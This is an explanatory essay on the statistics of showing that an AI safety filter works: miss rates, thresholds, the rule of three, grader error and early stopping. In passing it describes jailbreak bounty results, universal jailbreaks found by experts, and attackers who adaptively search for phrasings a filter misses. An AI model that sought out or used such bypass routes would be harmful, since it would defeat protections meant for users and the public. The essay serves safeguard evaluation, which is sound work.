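# How much testing evidence justifies the claim that a safety filter works

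## What a safety filter is and what it means to say that it works

A safety filter is a classifier, together with its threshold and surrounding software, that blocks or flags an AI system's inputs and outputs when a policy forbids them. Developers put filters around chatbots and other systems built on large language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse every time. Some filters detect hate speech or sexual content, and others detect help with weapons or computer intrusion. A developer who says that a filter works is making a claim about inputs that nobody has sent yet, but the evidence comes mostly from tests on a finite number of inputs. Software engineers have studied what a finite set of passed tests can establish since the 1970s. Only some of their answers apply to safety filters, partly because of how filters operate.

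### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question about chemistry. An input filter gives the question a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles what the policy forbids. If the score reaches a threshold, the surrounding software returns a refusal and the model never receives the question. Otherwise the model begins to write, and an output filter scores the reply as it grows. The reply can be cut off partway if its score reaches the threshold. Many filters compute more than one score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that returns an overall verdict, along with a verdict and a score for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence.

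How the parts fit together affects what gets through. If a system has an input filter and an output filter, and either can block an exchange, a forbidden exchange succeeds only when both fail. Their failures may not be independent, though. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that exploited the separation between the filters, which was possible because a reply can look harmless to a filter that has not read the request. The team, which works at the AI developer Anthropic, replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the request that led to it.

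Cunningham and colleagues then added a first-stage classifier that uses less computing power. It checks all traffic and passes about 10% to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to refuse. An exchange is stopped only if both stages flag it, so the system can't catch a forbidden exchange that the first stage misses. They therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the examples in their internal collections of attacks. A needless flag from the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

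### Misses, false blocks and the threshold

A miss is a forbidden item that the filter lets through, and a false block is a permitted item that it stops. The miss rate is the share of forbidden items that the filter lets through, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The invented counts below show one filter's results at three thresholds on the same 10,000 requests, 100 of which the policy forbids.

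| Threshold | Forbidden, blocked | Forbidden, passed (misses) | Permitted, blocked (false blocks) | Permitted, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 9,890 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 495 | 9,405 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses 10 of the 100 forbidden requests, which is a miss rate of 10% and a recall of 90%. It also blocks 99 of the 9,900 permitted requests, a false-block rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches seven more forbidden requests and blocks 396 more permitted ones. The classifier and each request's score are the same in every row, and changing only the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Overall accuracy is a poor summary of these errors, because the filter is right on 98.9% of requests at 0.5, while a program that blocked nothing would be right on 99%.

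Developers often choose the threshold by setting an acceptable rate of false blocks, and the miss rate then depends on that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, compared two filter designs at thresholds where each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A developer may accept more false blocks when the feared harm is large. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5, a band of mostly harmless requests that the classifiers block because they are too similar to forbidden ones. It made this band wider than for earlier models. *A Biosecurity Agent*, a 2025 paper on safeguards for biology, found that stricter settings let fewer attacks succeed but produced more false positives.

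A filter has to trade one error rate against the other only while its scores stay the same; a better classifier can lower both. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which compares how AI systems handle biology questions, found that systems could refuse more dangerous questions without refusing correspondingly more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers added 0.38% to the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the later system refused 0.05% of them and let fewer attacks succeed. These refusal rates measure how much the filter burdens its users. They don't measure how many attacks it misses, since a disconnected filter would refuse no harmless queries while missing every attack.

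### Three claims in one phrase

"The filter works" may mean that it misses little of the forbidden content in ordinary traffic, that it misses little of each kind of forbidden content, or that someone who deliberately looks for a miss will not find one. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

A miss rate on ordinary traffic is an average weighted by the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the filter receives in actual use, so it depends mostly on how the filter handles common kinds of content. Suppose that 90 of the 100 forbidden requests in the table are insults and 10 ask for help with a weapon, and that at the threshold of 0.5 the filter misses 2 of the insults and 8 of the weapons requests. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the filter misses 80% of the weapons requests, which matter most.

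Test results for real filters do vary this much between kinds of content. OpenAI's document on its moderation model reports results for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that the policy forbids. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it, at most 1, summarises how well the filter's scores separate forbidden content from permitted content. On text from public data, OpenAI measured 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts, 0.673 for instructions for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some of that spread may arise because some categories are rarer in the test data, which tends to shrink the area. Still, a buyer worried about self-harm instructions would learn little from an average over all thirteen categories.

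Resistance to search is also different from a miss rate on a fixed mix of inputs. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 forbidden requests as people ordinarily phrase them. Someone who keeps trying different phrasings would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to find one that gets through, and software can automate the attempts. That phrasing may then work repeatedly, for the person who found it and for anyone who learns of it, while the filter's miss rate for ordinary users remains 0.01%.

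The two-stage filter of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, could be nearly faultless on ordinary traffic and still fail against a determined attacker. In a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, participants sent it 569,000 queries and found five attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. None drew answers to all eight at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. Dividing five by the number of queries doesn't give a miss rate, because the five are whole attacks, not single missed items. But participants would have quickly beaten a filter that often let plainly worded requests through, so it is reasonable to infer that this one misses little when nobody is trying to get past it. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, did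 find universal jailbreaks for the same filter, each a single attack approach that defeats the safeguards for most forbidden requests in a domain.

### When passing tests is enough

Each of the three claims needs a rule, stated before testing, for when a set of tests is enough to support it. Software engineers call such a rule an adequacy criterion. The idea goes back to *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), in which Goodenough and Gerhart asked under what conditions passing a test would show that a program has no errors.

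Their definitions, as Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates them, start from the set D of all possible inputs. For each input d, OK(d) means that the program behaves correctly on d. A test set T is a part of D, and the program passes T if OK(t) holds for every t in T. A criterion C picks out the test sets that count as adequate. It can have two properties:

- C is *reliable* if the program passes either all of the test sets that satisfy C or none of them.
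- C is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, it fails at least one test set that satisfies C.

A criterion that is both valid and reliable is *ideal*, and passing a single test set that satisfies an ideal criterion proves the program correct. To see why, consider a program that passes one such test set, T, but is wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails some other test set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is also reliable, the program must then fail T too, which is a contradiction.

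A criterion for choosing test prompts can have one of these two properties without the other. The criterion "the test set consists of these 500 forbidden prompts" is reliable because only one test set satisfies it, so there can be only one verdict. It is not valid if the filter's only misses lie outside the 500. The criterion "one forbidden prompt from each of the thirteen categories" is valid because any prompt that the filter misses belongs to some category, so a tester could pick it. It is not reliable, because another tester would probably pick a different prompt and find no misses.

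For any given program, a criterion is always reliable, valid or both. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, credit this to Weyuker and Ostrand. It follows from the definitions, because if a criterion is unreliable, the program fails at least one of its test sets, and one such failure is enough to make the criterion valid. It is hard to find a criterion that has both properties and to know that it does. Exhaustive testing has both, but nobody can run every possible prompt. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties for programs in general. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which running every statement or every path of a program still left the test unreliable. On Bougé's reading of the theorem, which seems right, testing of this kind is a special form of proof in which running the tests is the easy part. Someone must first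 prove that the criterion has both properties, and no one has done this for a safety filter.

After that, researchers turned from ideal criteria to usable ones. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, defined a criterion as a set of rules for deciding whether testing has been sufficient, and asked what any sensible set of rules must satisfy. Her basic axioms, in the survey's wording slightly simplified, are these:

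- Applicability: for every program some finite test set is adequate.
- Non-exhaustive applicability: for at least one program, an adequate test set leaves out some of the possible inputs.
- Monotonicity: adding tests to an adequate set leaves it adequate.
- Inadequate empty set: having run no tests is never enough.

These demands are weak, since a rule that required only one prompt, whichever it was, would meet all four. Weyuker's remaining axioms, which are mostly negative, exclude that rule. Under them, two programs with very similar text or behaviour may still need different tests, and a set of tests can be adequate for a whole program but not for its parts, or for the parts but not for the whole. These negative axioms are the useful ones for filters. A test set that sufficed for last month's classifier may not suffice for the retrained version, and separate results for the two stages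 of a cascade do not establish how the whole cascade performs.

Only two of the five existing criteria that Weyuker examined satisfied every axiom. Critics answered that the axioms still accepted too many criteria. According to Zhu and colleagues, Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, were among those who doubted that axioms that fail to separate most known criteria could help anyone choose between them. The doubt is fair, because the axioms can rule out a bad criterion, but a filter's tester still has to find a good one and argue for it.

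Zhu and colleagues also distinguish between using a criterion as a stopping rule, which returns yes or no, and using it as a measurement, which returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a program's statements that the tests have run. Choosing a minimum degree turns the measurement into a stopping rule, much as a threshold turns a filter's score into a verdict. In both uses, the criterion's inputs are a program, a test set and a specification of what the program should do.

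### Why a filter is harder to test than ordinary software

A safety filter has no full specification, only a policy in ordinary language that may not settle the right verdict on a given text. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 classifiers includes a class of "high-risk dual use" requests, such as attempts to break into a computer system. Such an attempt can be a crime, or it can be routine work for a security tester hired by the system's owner. The difference depends on who is asking and with what authorisation, and the request may not reveal either. Identical requests can therefore deserve different verdicts, whereas Goodenough and Gerhart's OK(d) assumes one right answer for each input d. For now, Anthropic blocks the whole class. This makes the intended verdict definite but refuses legitimate testers, and it leaves open whether such a refusal counts as a false block or as correct behaviour.

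Policies also change, which makes old labels out of date. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates classifiers that read a written policy and apply it to a text. Before scoring them on a test set from 2022, OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies to account for policy changes since then.

Even under a fixed policy, someone or something must decide whether each of the filter's verdicts was right. Testers call this decider the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It compares real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything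 that is correct. In general, no practical oracle is both. The paper notes that human judgement is the last resort when automatic methods run out.

Testing a program requires an oracle, which is a way to decide whether each output is correct. The oracle for a sorting program is simple, because anyone can check that a list is in order. The oracle for a filter is a panel of labellers, who may disagree, or another language model, which can make errors. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write a marking scheme for each forbidden question and to grade the replies. They counted a reply as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's reply. Half is a defensible cut-off, but a different one would have given different counts.

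Small errors in the oracle can greatly distort the measured miss rate. At the threshold of 0.5, the filter misses 10 of 100 forbidden requests. If the oracle recognises all 100 but also labels 1% of the 9,900 permitted requests as forbidden, it adds 99 wrongly labelled requests. The filter rightly passes about 98 of these, and each counts as a miss. The apparent miss rate is then 108 out of 199, or 54%, although the true rate is 10%. Labelling forbidden requests as permitted is the more dangerous error. If the oracle is a model that fails to recognise the same forbidden requests as the filter, it will label them as permitted and the filter's misses won't be counted.

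Published scores can leave it unclear how much of the error is due to the filter. In an internal test, OpenAI gave its larger policy-reading classifier several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the verdicts matched the reference labels for every policy. The classifier got 46.3% of texts right, and the best model in the comparison got 52.2%. With ten policies, even a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each, independently, would score only about 48% on this measure. Readers also can't tell from a mismatch whether the classifier misread the policy or the label was open to dispute.

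The last difficulty is that some inputs come from opponents. Weyuker and Ostrand proposed dividing the possible inputs into groups within which a program is either right on every member or wrong on every member, so that one test per group would be enough. Bougé calls the assumption that a group is uniform in this way a uniformity hypothesis. It is often reasonable for a payroll program, whose users have no interest in finding the one odd salary figure that breaks it. But an opponent of a safety filter will search a group that the filter seems to handle well for the one member that it does not. He can also start after the tests are over, watch how the released filter responds and adjust his next attempt, so the inputs that matter most to the claim of resistance may not have existed when the testers drew up their set.

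## How many clean tests bound the miss rate

The easiest claim to support with numbers is one about the miss rate on a fixed mix of forbidden requests, because it leaves out the determined opponent. Suppose testers draw requests at random from this mix and the filter blocks every one. The filter may still miss requests they did not draw. Simple probability limits how many, provided that the tests are independent, the testers notice every miss, and they fixed the number of tests in advance. Real test sets often break these conditions, and then a clean run proves less than its size suggests.

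### The bound from a clean run

Let p be the filter's unknown miss rate. The filter blocks a randomly drawn forbidden request with probability 1 − p, so it blocks n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. A filter that misses 1% of forbidden requests has a 37% chance of a clean run on 100 tests and a 5% chance on 299. The upper confidence bound is the miss rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

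(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A clean run would be even less likely at any higher miss rate. To find the number of clean tests n needed for a chosen bound p, a tester can solve the formula for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a bound of 1%, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299 tests.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when a report lists no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They give the rule for n above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

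| Clean tests | Upper confidence bound on the miss rate | Expected misses in 10,000 forbidden requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column shows how many misses to expect if the filter's miss rate equals the bound, though the true rate may be much lower. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many tests. Even the bottom row allows a miss rate of 0.01%, at which the filter has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 10,000 forbidden requests.

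The 95% describes the test procedure. If the miss rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. In a study of self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both. Suppose that 90 filters out of 100 miss exactly 1% of forbidden requests and the other 10 miss 0.1%. If each filter takes 299 tests, about 4.5 of the 90 worse filters and 7.4 of the 10 better ones will have clean runs. More than a third of the filters that pass will therefore have the 1% miss rate that the testers wanted to exclude.

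### When the filter misses a few

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, also covers runs with misses. If testers find k misses in n tests, the upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%. For one miss, that means solving

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The left side adds the probability of no misses to the probability of exactly one. With one miss, bounding the miss rate at 1% takes 473 tests, compared with 299 when there are none. For small p, the number of tests needed is about 4.74/p with one miss, 6.30/p with two and 10.51/p with five.

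A plan that allows no misses needs the fewest tests to reach a given bound, but it fails many good filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests with no misses, and a 92% chance of passing 473 tests with at most one miss. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing under either plan.

Bounding the miss rate separately for each kind of content takes more tests. A developer who wants a bound of 1% in each of thirteen categories needs 299 clean tests in each, or 3,887 in all. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all thirteen hold may be as low as 51%. Running 554 clean tests per category gives 95% confidence that all thirteen hold. Averaging the thirteen 1% bounds to get an overall miss rate of up to 1% overstates the bound, because the 3,887 clean tests together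 bound the average across categories at 0.08%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining rule-of-three figures compounds their pessimism.

### What a clean result does to the odds

A decision about releasing a filter depends on how likely the filter is to be bad, and a confidence bound alone does not supply that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should move the odds. Kaur writes about AI models that produce harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter's misses. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable rate p and an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of a clean run under the unacceptable rate, divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

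Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, Λ for a clean run of that size is 0.073, which divides the odds by almost 14. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who began with a 50% belief that the system is unacceptable would still have a 44% belief.

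How small Λ must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur defines the loss ratio L as the loss from releasing an unacceptable system divided by the loss from a needless delay. Release is the better choice when the odds that the system is unacceptable are at most 1/L. If the odds before testing were O, the likelihood ratio Λ of a clean result must be at most 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs a ratio of at most 0.01. For an unacceptable rate of 1%, this takes ln 0.01 / ln(0.99/0.995) = 914.1, so 915 clean tests. The same calculation gives the other entries in the last three rows below, and the first row repeats the confidence bound.

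| What a clean run achieves | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has under a 5% chance at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The number of clean tests needed also depends on how likely the regulator thought the filter was to be acceptable before testing. At a rate of 1% and a loss ratio of 100, a regulator who thought it nine times as likely to be acceptable as not needs 478 clean tests, while one who thought it nine times as likely to be unacceptable needs 1,351.

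Kaur assumes that no one could afford more than 100,000 independent tests and concludes that, if the unacceptable miss rate is below about 0.0014%, no clean benchmark can even halve the odds that the filter has that rate. Developers should then look for other evidence instead of a larger benchmark. This advice is sound, but the exact cutoff depends on two choices. One is the assumed budget. The other is setting the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unacceptable one, reducing the odds a hundredfold at an unacceptable rate of 1% would take 509 clean tests instead of 915.

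Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The arithmetic is right, but both results are evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unacceptable system would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 tries. At a rate of 0.1%, a clean run still suggests that the system is acceptable, but a single harmful output suggests that it isn't and is the stronger evidence of the two.

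Kaur then compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. A run with no harmful outputs bounds the rate at 0.57% on AdvBench and at 0.14% on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight have the 299 items needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

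This audit uses only the size of each suite, as Kaur acknowledges, and some of the suites provide less evidence about a filter's miss rate than their size suggests. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest are harmless, so they can reveal only false blocks. The 2,100-item suite is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. A clean run on any suite bounds the miss rate only for inputs like those in the suite.

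Comparing the miss rates of two filters takes more tests than bounding the miss rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% miss rate, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each version. Tests on the eight suites would detect such an improvement between 15% and 59% of the time, depending on the suite, so finding no difference between two filters on one suite is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

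### Prompts that share a template

People who build test sets often write a few templates and fill in the details, or ask a language model to paraphrase a prompt many times. If the filter blocks one version, it will probably block the others, so testing them adds little information.

When prompts come in families, statisticians measure the loss of evidence with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between the filter's results on two prompts from the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 10,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the prompts count as about 2,900 independent ones. A clean run then bounds the miss rate at about 0.1%, whereas 10,000 independent prompts would bound it at 0.03%.

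Kaur cautions that the design effect is an approximation based on variance, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own miss rate. For the same 10,000 prompts, that model bounds the miss rate at about 0.06%, as 4,900 independent prompts would. The design-effect figure is more conservative. When misses are rare, a clean run with this family size and correlation is equivalent to at least about 2,900 independent tests, whatever the pattern of results.

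A clean run can't be used to estimate the correlation within families, because its results never vary. A cautious tester with no other estimate can count each family as one test. The 10,000 prompts then count as 400, and the bound on the miss rate rises to 0.75%.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt also creates families. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but no one can calculate it from the published counts.

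### Graders that overlook harm

A tester who knows that every test prompt is forbidden can count the prompts that get past the filter. But many tests count a miss only when the guarded system then gives a harmful reply. A grader, often a language model, decides which replies are harmful, and every harmful reply it overlooks is recorded as a clean result instead of a miss.

Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it recognises, and let c be its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it correctly labels harmless. If the true miss rate is θ, the grader will on average report a rate of

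r = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ), which gives θ = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the grader flags 2% of tests as misses. If it detects only 40% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, the true miss rate is 5%. If it detects 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the true miss rate is about 1.3%.

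The correction works badly with a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the denominator, s + c − 1, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.9, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

If a grader reports no misses and never raises false alarms, the corrected estimate of the miss rate is zero whatever the grader's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic grader that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a set of AI agents and reported no failures in one batch. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

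Human labels show a grader's sensitivity, s, which is the share of harmful outputs it recognises. If the filter's true miss rate is θ, the grader reports misses in at least s × θ of tests on average, so a tester can bound θ by dividing the clean-run bound by s. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured sensitivity on 596 model outputs that people had labelled. A classifier built for grading recognised 97.4% of the harmful ones, and three general-purpose models recognised between 6% and 65%. With 2,995 clean tests, the bound on the miss rate is 0.10% for the dedicated classifier, 0.15% for the best general-purpose model and 1.7% for the worst.

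Testers also have to estimate the grader's sensitivity, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a perfect score on a small sample does not show that the sensitivity is perfect. If a grader recognises all of 50 known harmful replies, its sensitivity could still be as low as 94%. Allowing for uncertainty in both the sensitivity and the test results raises the miss-rate bound given by 2,995 clean tests to about 0.13%. The 50 replies must also resemble the ones that get past the filter, since the grader may miss the same kinds of replies as the filter does.

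Graders can err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human verdicts on 6,442 samples and found that the graders greatly overstated the success of attacks, partly because attacks produce distorted text unlike the graders' training examples. Testers can correct this error with little effort by having people check each reply the grader flags. To find harm the grader missed, people must read a sample of the replies it passed, and that sample must be large if misses are rare.

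### Stopping when the result looks good

The binomial formulas assume that testers chose the number of tests before they started. Suppose a developer plans 299 tests for a bound of 1%, finds one miss and extends the run to 473 tests, the number that allows one miss. Each plan alone would pass a filter with a 1% miss rate just under 5% of the time. Together they pass it 7.6% of the time, because a filter that fails the first plan can still pass the second. A further extension, to 628 tests with two misses allowed, raises the figure to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, the developer would be certain to pass such a filter eventually.

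Testing again after each repair has a similar effect. If a developer patches the filter after every failed run, and ten successive versions each still miss 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will pass 299 fresh tests without a miss. A reader who sees only the last run cannot tell that earlier versions failed.

Some methods remain valid no matter when the testers stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains one of them, the e-value, as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the filter's miss rate is at least 1%, and the gambler starts with a stake of 1. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, after each clean test and by 0.2 after each miss. If the miss rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 ×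 (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average.

If the hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Testers can therefore check the stake after every test and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20, a rule that *CELEUS* (2026) applies to tests of language models. With this bet, rejecting the hypothesis takes 373 tests if there are no misses, and each miss adds about 200. On a clean run, that is 74 more tests than if the number were fixed in advance, but testers are free to stop or continue at will.

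Other methods that let testers stop at any time can require far more tests. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that also holds at every stopping time, but its formula needs about 32,300 clean tests to reach a bound of 1%. The formula allows for as much random variation as a rate near 50% would produce, and results vary much less when the rate is near zero. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for a different purpose, to cover audits in which testers choose each new test after seeing earlier results.

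Some Bayesians reply that the reason for stopping is irrelevant because, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues, a posterior probability depends only on the prior beliefs and the data. They are right about the posterior, but a developer who stops testing when the results look favourable can still pass bad filters more often than an outsider would accept. The paper also warns that the method may fail if testers choose items adaptively or the model changes during the run.

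### Limits that software engineers found

The problem of testing for rare failures predates safety filters. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. At that limit, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

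Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures are found early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

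Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean run. In their model, after a clean run of length t₀, the probability of no failures over a further length t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 10,000 clean tests, such an observer would give the filter a 91% chance of blocking all of the next 1,000 forbidden requests, but only a 50% chance of blocking all of the next 10,000.

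Computing time is a smaller obstacle for filters. Butler and Finelli's largest figures are for software that handles ten inputs a second and that testers cannot run faster. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month, but that testers could run at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A filter can also process test prompts faster than forbidden requests arrive. Suppose it receives 1,000 forbidden requests a day and should miss fewer than one a year. Its miss rate must be below 1 in 365,000, and showing this takes about 1.1 million clean tests, or 30 hours at ten a second.

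But someone must also find 1.1 million independent forbidden requests and check that each is forbidden. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and they reject the common belief that they had set a fixed number for it.

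Combining filters doesn't remove the need for large samples to verify a low miss rate. Two filters that each miss 1% of forbidden requests together miss 0.01% if they fail independently, but still 1% if they fail on the same requests. Butler and Finelli show that assuming independence only hides the testing problem, because checking the combined rate directly takes as many tests as checking a single system of the same quality. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict.

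### When earlier evidence can replace tests

A tester who already has good reason to trust a filter may need fewer tests. Conservative Bayesian inference makes use of such trust without asking for a complete set of prior beliefs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask an assessor only for a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after testing. For a clean run, that distribution puts the remaining 10% of belief just above the claimed bound p, where failures are hardest to detect. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, confidence in the bound after n clean tests is at least

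θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

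The formula gives similar results for a filter with a design goal of 0.01% and a claimed bound of 0.1%. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, supporting the claim takes 830 clean tests, compared with 2,995 for the classical bound. With 50% confidence it takes 3,270, and with 10%, 5,710. The method saves tests only if prior confidence is above about 56%. Zhao and colleagues point out that no number of clean tests will support a bound tighter than the design goal.

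The saving is real only if the prior confidence is justified, and it is difficult to justify for filters. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A filter's central part is a learned classifier, which they cannot verify that way. A developer could instead cite past successes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n similar projects should put the next one's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten. But to know from testing alone that ten earlier filters met a 0.01% miss-rate goal, the developer would have needed about 30,000 clean tests of each. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that clean tests of an old version do not count for a retrained one.

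Statisticians disagree about whether estimates should be deliberately pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a full prior that uses all the available information, because cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. Zhao and colleagues object that a full prior adds assumptions nobody can justify, which strongly affect the conclusion when there are few or no failures. This objection seems decisive for a filter with a clean record. But Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case prior depends on the claim, so a cautious estimate of the failure rate may not give a cautious forecast of future performance.

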